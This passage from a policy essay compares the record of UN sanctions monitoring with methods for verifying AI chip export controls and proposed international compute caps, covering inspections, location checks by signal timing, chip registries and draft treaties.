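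Two precedents that Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on, nuclear non-proliferation and vaccine coordination during the pandemic, give poorer states some reason to doubt such promises. The nuclear treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and many of them complain that they got too little of it. During the pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses for themselves, while the pool meant to supply poorer countries ran short. A state with few chips would be wise to insist on receiving its share before its own obligations begin.

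## Checking compliance

Companies and governments have less reason to obey a restriction that hurts them if they suspect others are cheating. Someone therefore has to check where the restricted goods are and produce findings that others will believe. The UN sanctions of the 1990s relied on customs advisers at borders, weapons inspectors inside the target country, and expert panels that could only investigate and report.

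### What sanctions monitors caught and missed

From October 1992, European countries and the United States sent customs officers to help Yugoslavia's neighbours enforce the UN trade ban, starting with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. A lorry driver might show papers for a load of fuel bound for Macedonia, which a border guard could not easily verify. The visiting officers could send the details to a communications centre in Brussels, which checked them with the load's supposed countries of origin and destination. These checks made forged documents much riskier to use.

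But the foreign officers could only advise. Local customs staff decided whether to search a lorry or turn it back, and their governments sometimes had strong reasons to let it through. Macedonia depended on trade with Serbia, especially after Greece imposed an embargo on Macedonia in 1994, and goods kept crossing the Serbian border. Smugglers also brought in fuel through Albania.

The weapons inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers. From 1996, governments had to tell them in advance about exports that Iraq might use for weapons, including when each item would arrive and where it would go, according to Wallensteen and colleagues. Inspectors could destroy any of these items that arrived undeclared. They could also check university laboratories, chemical plants and breweries.

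Inspectors made one of their biggest discoveries by comparing Iraq's imports with its needs. Iraq had imported tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Faced with this evidence, it admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. Inspectors had visited the programme's main factory in 1991, but Iraq had passed it off as an animal feed plant.

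Inspections work badly when they only check what the target has declared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that this is partly why the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. Inspectors also need to be in the country. Iraq smuggled in missile engines while they were away between 1998 and 2002, and they found the engines when they returned.

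UN inspectors in Iraq depended on outside pressure for access. Iraq obstructed them from 1991, and in 1998 the UN Secretary-General flew to Baghdad to negotiate entry to presidential sites. The agreement soon broke down, and the inspectors left. For their first five years they had no UN funding, so their chairman raised money from individual governments.

UN expert panels had the least power. These small groups of specialists investigate violations and report to the Security Council, but they can't search premises, compel anyone to answer or impose penalties. They can still embarrass people publicly, as the panel on Angola did in 2000 when it accused the presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso of helping the UNITA rebels evade sanctions. The North Korea panel named ships that were secretly transferring fuel at sea, but it could not stop them, because every Council member had to agree before the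 UN blacklisted a ship. Many governments didn't answer the panel's letters.

### Ten ways to check on chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. Some check where the chips are, and others check who is using them or what for. They rated the methods' effectiveness by judgement, without testing. A high rating means even a well-funded, state-backed buyer would find the method difficult to evade. They give dollar figures only for signal timing, so the other costs in the table are rough comparisons.

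| Method | Cost | Intrusiveness | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low, if software reads most of them | Low | Low | Forged papers, and a weak trail after resale |
| Site visits | High, because trained staff must travel | High | High | Staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Medium, mostly during installation | Medium | Fake video |
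| Live video tours | Medium | Medium | Medium | Fake video and staged equipment |
| Random return requests | Medium, for secure storage and trained staff | Medium | High | Swapped labels and replicas |
| Signal timing | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | Low | High | Works only on chips that are switched on and connected |
| Customer checks before a sale | Medium | Low | Medium | Front companies |
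| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Low | Medium | Sellers may not report every customer |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Low | Low | Low | Front companies with a plausible business |
| Audits of rented compute | Medium | Medium | Medium | Customers can split their use between providers |

An auditor can trace documents by picking some chips at random and following each one through its licence, invoice, shipping papers and warehouse records. This can catch an American company that sells directly to a forbidden buyer. It works less well after a resale, because small resellers all over the world handle the chips and American law does not usually hold the manufacturer responsible for what they do. When servers with Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer,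 according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte's records could not show how the servers got from Malaysia to Shanghai.

Customer checks are meant to prevent illegal sales. The seller finds out who owns and runs the buyer, compares their names with US blacklists and asks what the chips are for. An order too large for the buyer's business is a warning sign, and a seller who deliberately avoids asking about it is still liable under BIS rules. A front company with real premises and a believable business plan may still pass. The checks also happen before the sale, so they can't show where the chips go afterwards.

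### How many chips an inspector has to see

An inspector can detect missing chips at a site by checking a random sample instead of counting every chip. Suppose that records list 10,000 chips at a data centre and 5% of them are missing. The inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those chips. Each chip has a 95% chance of being there, so the chance that all 60 are there is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing.

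| Share of chips missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chips missing from a site of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 100 |

The necessary sample hardly depends on the size of the site, so inspectors can check even a very large data centre by sampling relatively few chips. But a small percentage of a large site is still a lot of chips. An inspector who checks 60 chips at a site of 100,000 will probably miss the theft of 1,000.

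Large-scale diversion is much easier to find. Nvidia could not account for about 37% of the chips Megaspeed imported. With a full list of serial numbers, a random sample of ten chips would have had a 99% chance of including a missing one.

Getting that list may be harder than doing the inspection. BIS has records of how many chips a company has received over the years, but its general rules don't require the company to keep a current inventory. Only data centres in a pre-approval programme must keep one and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Inspectors could then check an owner's account against the registry, as they could in Iraq with records of what the country had imported.

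### Why inspectors should test chips, not read labels

Checking serial numbers fails if someone can move the labels. In the Super Micro case, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the defendants put the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers that did not work. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

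The 95% in the sampling example holds only if the inspector always recognises a missing chip. If dummies have replaced 5% of the chips and the inspector spots only one dummy in ten, each check has a 0.5% chance of revealing the fraud, and a sample of 60 finds it only about 26% of the time. If the dummies fool the inspector every time, no sample is large enough to reveal the fraud, even if every chip in the building is fake.

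Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, examine the labels for tampering, and compare the identity papers of everyone present with names the company supplied in advance. The most reliable test uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each advanced chip. Unlike a label, which anyone can move, the key can't be copied without breaking the chip's security. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector compares the signature with the manufacturer's records.

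If the server is connected to the internet, a dummy could still pass this test by forwarding the inspector's number to the real chip in China and returning the correct signature. The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks first, or time the reply to detect the delay that forwarding adds.

An electricity meter provides a cruder check. At full load, 10,000 H100s and their servers draw around 13 megawatts, so a hall full of dummies would use suspiciously little power. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, but this check only has to show that the machines are running.

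Site visits therefore deserve their high rating only if inspectors do these tests. An official who only reads the stickers in a data centre will catch careless smugglers, but the people behind a $2.5 billion scheme can afford good replicas.

### Video checks and random returns

Inspectors can use video to check a site without travelling there. The UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands, and nuclear inspectors use sealed cameras to watch stored material. But software can now generate convincing live video, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that digitally sign their footage and placing each one in view of another. On a live video tour, the auditor can ask staff to open a particular server or hold up a code. Good dummy servers would look as convincing on video as in person, so auditors still need to test the chips.

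In a random return request, BIS would choose chips by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy, consulate or trade office, where trained staff could examine them. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

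That comparison holds only if the requests are spread thinly. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a site with 2,000 chips replaces about nine annually, while a sample of 60 would take 3% of its chips at once. Returns make more sense as a check on a whole country. If Malaysia had 100,000 registered chips and 5% had disappeared, a recall of 60 would affect only 0.06% of the total and have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

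The deadline also does not rule out cheating, since a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Singapore in about four hours. A smuggler would have to find the right chip, remove it from a working server and get it through customs, which is possible for one chip but difficult for dozens. Requiring owners to use an established shipping company would help, because the company would record where it collected the parcel.

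### What a fast reply rules out

Signal timing can check every connected chip without a visit. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal that makes the round trip in one millisecond has covered at most 200 km, and the chip must be within 100 km of the server. In general, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) sets out:

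maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, which has a landmark server. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away in southern China, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even from Hainan, the Chinese island province about 2,000 km away, a reply would take at least 20 milliseconds.

| Round-trip time to a server in Singapore | Greatest possible distance | What officials can conclude |
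|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | The chip is in or very near Singapore |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | It may be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in Thailand or China |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | It is not in southern China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | It could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a slow connection |

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use dedicated fibre to make a distant chip seem closer. This might fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which would take about 17 milliseconds to get from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 15 milliseconds therefore can't be in Shenzhen.

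A slow reply does not prove that a chip has left its approved location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that indirect routes and network congestion can delay a signal, and that an owner can also delay it on purpose. Officials should therefore require each chip to reply quickly from its approved location and investigate those that fail, rather than try to prove that a particular chip is in China. The Security Council similarly required Iraq to show that it had disarmed.

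With several landmark servers, officials can narrow down a chip's location further. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for mandatory checks, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km). *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports test margins of 79 km for a chip with many landmarks nearby and 298 km for one whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away. Any of these margins is small enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but too large to identify which of two neighbouring data centres holds a chip.

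The system would be cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy, and says that a firmware update would prepare the chips. The table's running costs come from an earlier proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The highest, $12.5 million a year, is about a tenth of BIS's enforcement budget for 2026, and chipmakers would probably pay it.

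The main gap in these checks is between the factory and the data centre, because a chip in a crate can't reply to a landmark server. A smuggler can take it to China and never connect it to one. The missing reply would be suspicious only if officials knew that the chip existed and when it should have come online, which again requires a registry. Someone who extracted a chip's key or took control of a landmark server could also fake a reply.

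Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal timing as a routine check on every chip, video when something looks wrong, and site visits for the riskiest exports. This is a sensible way to use a small number of inspectors, but it would not find chips that were in China before the system began.

### Auditing rented compute

A chip can stay exactly where it should be while a forbidden customer uses it from abroad. To check for this, an auditor can examine a cloud company's billing records and calculate how much computing each customer has done:

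operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use

For example, a customer that runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed performs about 10²⁴ operations. The number of chips and the time come from the bills, but the share of peak speed is often a guess. If the true share was 60%, the customer performed 50% more operations.

A customer can also hide how many chips it rents by using several companies. If six unrelated providers each rent it 500 H100s, each sees a modest customer, although the customer has 3,000 chips in total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies should share warnings about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Ansari adds that billing records don't cover chips that a company owns and runs itself.

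Software can also help identify what customers are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers trying to disguise their work. The audits are also fairly intrusive because they reveal how much computing each business buys and when.

Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November 2026 rule on renting and treated these audits as an option for the future. The audits are useful now because the rule depends on what a seller knows about a data centre's customers, and good usage records would make that knowledge much harder to deny.

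### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that can report where its chips are. Reuters reports that in December 2025 the company confirmed it had built technology that could indicate which country a chip was in. That month Nvidia presented the software as an optional tool for monitoring faults, temperature and power use. The customer installs it, and it can read data from a chip but not change how the chip works. Nvidia also said its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

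On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use this software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what will happen to companies that refuse. By Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, those chips would make up only about 1% of the total, even if they were all Blackwells.

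The requirement has other gaps. It applies to neoclouds, so a front company might avoid it by posing as another kind of business. Nvidia supports signed proof of identity only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News, although researchers have built a basic location check for the H100. It is unclear whether BIS will see the data outside an audit.

Many lawful buyers would probably accept tracking if it got them their chips sooner. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Dylan Martin, 2026), an American server company with customers in Malaysia says it would gladly promise to use the tracking software if that helped to win approval. BIS could encourage this by handling applications from tracked data centres first.

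Nvidia has nevertheless opposed a law that would make location checks compulsory. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says it does not put "secret tracking devices" in its products. A hidden control in a chip could give hackers a way in, and foreign customers might fear that the US government could switch off their data centres.

That is a good argument against remote shutdown, but the Chip Security Act does not require remote shutdown. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that says the bill does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. A signed reply to a landmark server reveals a chip's identity and rough location without giving anyone control over the chip. Any new network function adds some security risk, but Nvidia has accepted that risk for the customers it now requires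 to use Fleet Intelligence.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The working H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software support Foster's account, at least for checking which country a chip is in.

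The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, soon after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes that version as light regulation. It would recognise some of companies' existing security practices, let the commerce secretary waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness, and not force companies to build in tracking technology. It would also make chipmakers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

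Congressional leaders had not published the final text by 4 December 2026, but Eastland reports that the bill had changed little and still allowed either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

The choice between those two matters a great deal. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the committee's version allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random, so an owner could prepare for each visit. The Commerce Department might satisfy the law with audits on fixed dates in which inspectors rely on serial numbers. The Super Micro defendants allegedly used stickers and replicas to prepare for that kind of check.

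## Applying the sanctions record to an international limit on compute

The Chip Security Act would help the United States keep track of the chips it sells abroad. Under an international compute limit, the United States would also have to let other countries check the chips in its own data centres. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods tested on export controls could later help to monitor such an agreement. Whether those methods would be good enough depends on how much hidden computing the agreement can tolerate, and some limits can tolerate very little.

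### What the proposals would cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two proposals from 2025 would limit compute in different ways.

The "pause button" described by Al Ramiah and colleagues is a set of tools, not a treaty text. One tool, "offline licensing", allows each chip a fixed number of operations. The chip then stops or slows down, even without an internet connection, until a regulator issues a new licence. A version that runs in the chip's existing software could be ready within a year, but a skilled attacker might disable it. Tamper-proof versions need several years of research.

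*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely, which could take decades.

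| | Pause button | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What it caps | Training runs, perhaps at 10²⁵ operations, and possibly chip production | Training runs at 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models at 10²³ |
| Who joins | Left open, though chip-producing states would share out production quotas | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible |
| How breaches come to light | Counters in chips, a chip registry, customer checks and audits | Resident inspectors, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at 24 hours' notice |
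| What follows a breach | Chips stop working, and the violator loses access to parts and faces trade sanctions | Sanctions first, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to a declared site or monitor it in place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

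The draft's voting rules repeat a weakness of the UN Security Council. The United States and China would initially make up an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and surprise inspections would need the council's approval. Either country could therefore block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, much as Russia shut down the North Korea panel. The draft compensates by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts and letting any member act against a violator without the council's prior consent. The main deterrent to cheating by either of these nuclear-armed countries would therefore be the threat of sabotage or attack by the other.

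### How chips differ from oil, food and weapons parts

Oil and grain have many suppliers, but according to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips are made with a TSMC process that probably only two or three factories can run. The finding from Iraq that a partly enforced embargo works best on specialised goods should therefore apply strongly to AI chips. Other suppliers should also be less able to fill the gap than they were in Russia's case, especially if the limit covers Huawei's factories too. A state that wanted another source of chips would then need a secret factory, which is much harder to hide than a warehouse of smuggled chips.

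People don't need new AI chips to survive, so the evidence on child deaths and medicine shortages under sanctions has little bearing on a compute limit, particularly one that leaves existing models running. Public sympathy for civilians, which weakened support for the Iraq embargo, should also matter less. The pressure to relax a limit would come mainly from companies, as it did with the sanctions on Rhodesian chrome.

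Smuggled chips accumulate because each one works for several years, whereas oil and missile components are used once. If smugglers bring 100,000 chips a year into a country for four years, it may have 400,000 of them running at the end. Stricter enforcement later is therefore less likely to make up for a slow start. Iraq lost income as soon as its customers stopped buying oil, but closing a smuggling route doesn't remove the chips a country already has.

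Most sanctions monitoring relies on customs records and border checks, which are less useful for chips than for oil because people can use chips remotely from another country. An international limit could close more of this gap than export controls can. If Malaysia joined, inspectors could check a data centre there whoever its customers were, and the gap would remain only in countries outside the agreement.

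Unlike oil or wheat, chips also go out of date. This strengthens the suggestion from the Soviet case that a country relying on old technology falls further behind, but only while its rivals keep buying newer chips. If a treaty freezes everyone's training at the same level, old chips remain useful for exceeding that level.

### How much leakage each aim can bear

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 100 days last 8.64 million seconds. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would therefore deliver:

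10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

| H100s in one hidden project | Share of the world's 22 million H100e | Operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005% | 3.5 × 10²³ | 289 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 3 days |
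| 660,000 | 3% | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 1 hour | 11 hours |

The last row uses Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China by the end of 2025. This row gives an upper bound on what a hidden project could do with those chips, because they are scattered among many owners, some of whom bought only a few dozen. Distance between sites is becoming less of an obstacle, though. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind trained models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the data connections previously needed. A government could perhaps combine scattered chips this way, but it would have to involve many companies while keeping the project secret.

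When countries compete for shares of the world's compute, 10,000 chips hardly matter. They would have added about 0.05 percentage points to China's 9% share at the end of 2025. Even if that many chips got past the American export controls every year, China would still have much less compute than it would without the controls.

The same 10,000 chips would exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling by a factor of 35. To keep a secret year-long run below 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to ensure that no hidden project had more than about 80 H100s, or one in 275,000 of the world's H100 equivalents. For a ceiling of 10²⁵, the limit would be about 800 H100s. By comparison, up to 12% of Iraq's oil production was available for smuggling under one of the tightest embargoes on record.

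Leakage would also let a cheater take the lead under a universal cap, whereas chips smuggled past export controls help China reduce the American lead. If every honest developer stopped at 10²⁴ operations, a cheater with 10,000 chips could use 35 times as much compute in its largest model. The states that comply would be worse off relative to the cheater than if they had never signed.

A partly enforced limit on compute could still delay a hidden project. According to Epoch AI, xAI, a leading American developer, had the equivalent of roughly 660,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. A hidden project with 10,000 H100s would have one sixty-sixth of that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the hidden project would need almost four years before it could train a model as capable as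 xAI's compute could have trained in 2025. A project with 100,000 H100s would need less than two.

Evasion that defeats a ban can still leave a useful delay. Scher and colleagues want a ban because they think nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not meet that standard. It probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing it, and North Korea signed it and then left.

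Breaking the cap would not necessarily bring disaster, because Scher and colleagues set it below the level they consider dangerous, and slightly below the compute used to train some models that already existed. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But 10,000 hidden chips could do almost nine times as many in 100 days, which would use up much of the safety margin.

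### Finding the chips already in use

An export control mostly governs new sales, but a compute limit also has to cover chips that companies already own. New, closely tracked chips may soon outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger would remain, because it depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that, of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, investigators could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could therefore contain at most roughly a million chips. About 10,000 of them would be enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in a month, if they were as fast as H100s.

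The MIRI draft would start with the largest sites, monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100e from the first day, those above 1,000 within 10 days, and those above 100 within 100 days. Finding the smallest clusters would take two years. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find but are unsure about those with 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* is less confident, and considers even a site with 100,000 H100e hard to conceal but can't completely rule out a hidden one.

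Electricity use is one clue to a hidden data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a determined government might be able to supply it secretly. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about 13 megawatts and would stand out much less, since there were around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, according to a 2023 estimate. Inspectors would have to distinguish the hidden site from these and from many ordinary factories.

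*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could run 100,000 H100e under the sea, but that building and maintaining the site would be difficult and visible. Hiding the chips in a mine would be easier, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention there. Inspectors would therefore do better to investigate unexplained power use at industrial sites than to search the seabed.

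The American export controls could make this inventory harder. A Chinese company that bought smuggled chips has good reason to hide them from any inspector who might report to the US government. A treaty would probably need an amnesty for such owners. It could also offer them incentives. The MIRI draft suggests that governments buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored sites.

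### When training needs less compute

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take about 10²² in a little over four years. The MIRI draft would let anyone train at that level without supervision, and it estimates that 16 H100s could complete such a run in about a week. The agreement would then have to either lower its thresholds until they covered ordinary computers or stop the algorithms from improving.

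Scher and colleagues reluctantly choose to restrict the research. The draft would ban work on more capable general AI and have officials interview researchers and monitor where they work. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so officials may be able to track many of them. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with common hardware could develop a new approach unnoticed. A single invention can also bring years' worth of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

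The sanctions record offers the least support for the part of the plan that would control algorithms. Iraq's imports of bacterial nutrients revealed its biological weapons programme, but an algorithm leaves no similar trail of imports, and anyone can email it abroad.

A limit on compute also wouldn't remove models that have already been trained. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations in training, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The draft would ban substantial further training of these models but not their use. The draft warns that if existing models could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. That would require far more intrusive checks, so the draft becomes less adequate the longer governments wait.

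### Limits on the states that make the chips

Iraq's government helped organise the smuggling that UN sanctions were meant to stop. Under an international compute limit, China would have agreed to the rules, so its police and customs officers would be expected to enforce them. They could act against dealers who can now sell smuggled chips legally in China. Private smuggling should therefore be a smaller problem than it is under export controls, if the government means to comply.

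If a government decides to cheat on a compute limit, its police will protect the hidden project instead of shutting it down. The United States and China would be enforcing the limit against their own leading companies and military laboratories, and governments have a discouraging record of enforcing sanctions selectively. The US Congress allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome in breach of UN sanctions, and chrome is much less important than AI chips.

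Taiwan makes nearly all AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, under which Taiwan accepts international inspectors without being a party to the non-proliferation treaty. They would also require the Executive Council's consent for any transfer of chipmaking machines, even between members. The United States could then keep blocking sales of ASML's machines to China, but China would gain a veto over sales to everyone else, and each country might find the other's veto hard to accept.

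Openly leaving the treaty could be faster than cheating. A country with 100,000 H100s in a monitored site could expel the inspectors and pass 10²⁴ operations the same day. The draft requires a year's notice and says that a departing state must give up or disable its large clusters, but North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty shows that such clauses can do little to stop a determined government. The two countries could act faster if they installed switches that let each disable the other's chips, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them, but a government that fears sudden attack or blackmail is unlikely to want either.

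### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four tasks. They must confirm that declared computing was what the operator said it was, that the resulting models meet the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A careful cheater will use the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only half of hidden sites, the cheater would build a hidden site and have about a 50% chance of being caught.

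Their answer is to build six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden project, together they would have an 87.5% chance. But the last three layers all depend to some extent on people who know about the project. A government that keeps its staff loyal or frightened could weaken all three at once, so the combined chance would be lower.

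Those three are also the only layers that states could use soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari likewise finds that the hardware a treaty needs most is the least mature. Building counters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and spreading them widely would take another four years. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to insist on the counters.

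Ansari thinks the hardware only needs to show evidence of tampering, not prevent it. The seals that nuclear inspectors use work the same way. They don't stop anyone from removing uranium, but a broken seal shows inspectors that somebody may have done so.

An employee's report exposed the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair, which suggests that whistleblowers could help enforce a limit on compute. But Japan took more than a year to act on the report. A tip about a hidden data centre would be of little use after a similar delay, because 10,000 chips could exceed either ceiling within a month.

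The layers are also too coarse for the stricter proposal, the MIRI draft. Baker and colleagues designed them to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months. For example, 3,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Checks designed to detect runs of that size would suit a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, but they could miss a run several times larger than the MIRI draft allows.

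### Objections to a limit

Many people who accept that advanced AI is dangerous still doubt that a treaty is the right response. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) analyses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that the MIRI draft takes as its starting point. It finds that the book argues far more fully that advanced AI is dangerous than that a treaty is the best remedy or should be adopted now.

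Critics who think a limit can't be enforced are probably right about a permanent ban at 10²⁴ operations, because a small number of hidden chips would be enough to break it. Their argument is weaker against a higher limit meant to gain a few years. A hidden project large enough to cancel that delay would need tens of thousands of chips, and intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

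Scher and colleagues admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the risk. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would have little reason to build it in secret. But leaders may disagree about the danger, and the treaty would be most fragile if they did, because the government that took the danger less seriously would see cheating as an opportunity to get ahead.

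Some researchers would rather invest in defences against dangerous AI, or use AI to work out how to make later systems safe. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may be much easier to carry out than to stop, and that early AI systems may be too weak or untrustworthy to do the safety research. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the alternatives, but they don't show that a treaty would work better.

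A limit could also be unwise even if states obeyed it. The MIRI draft accepts that a limit would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse, but holds that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

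The provision for military strikes is harder to defend. A state would not need the council's approval in advance, so it could bomb a data centre based on mistaken intelligence. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 followed a similar mistake about hidden weapons, and Iraq, unlike the United States or China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.
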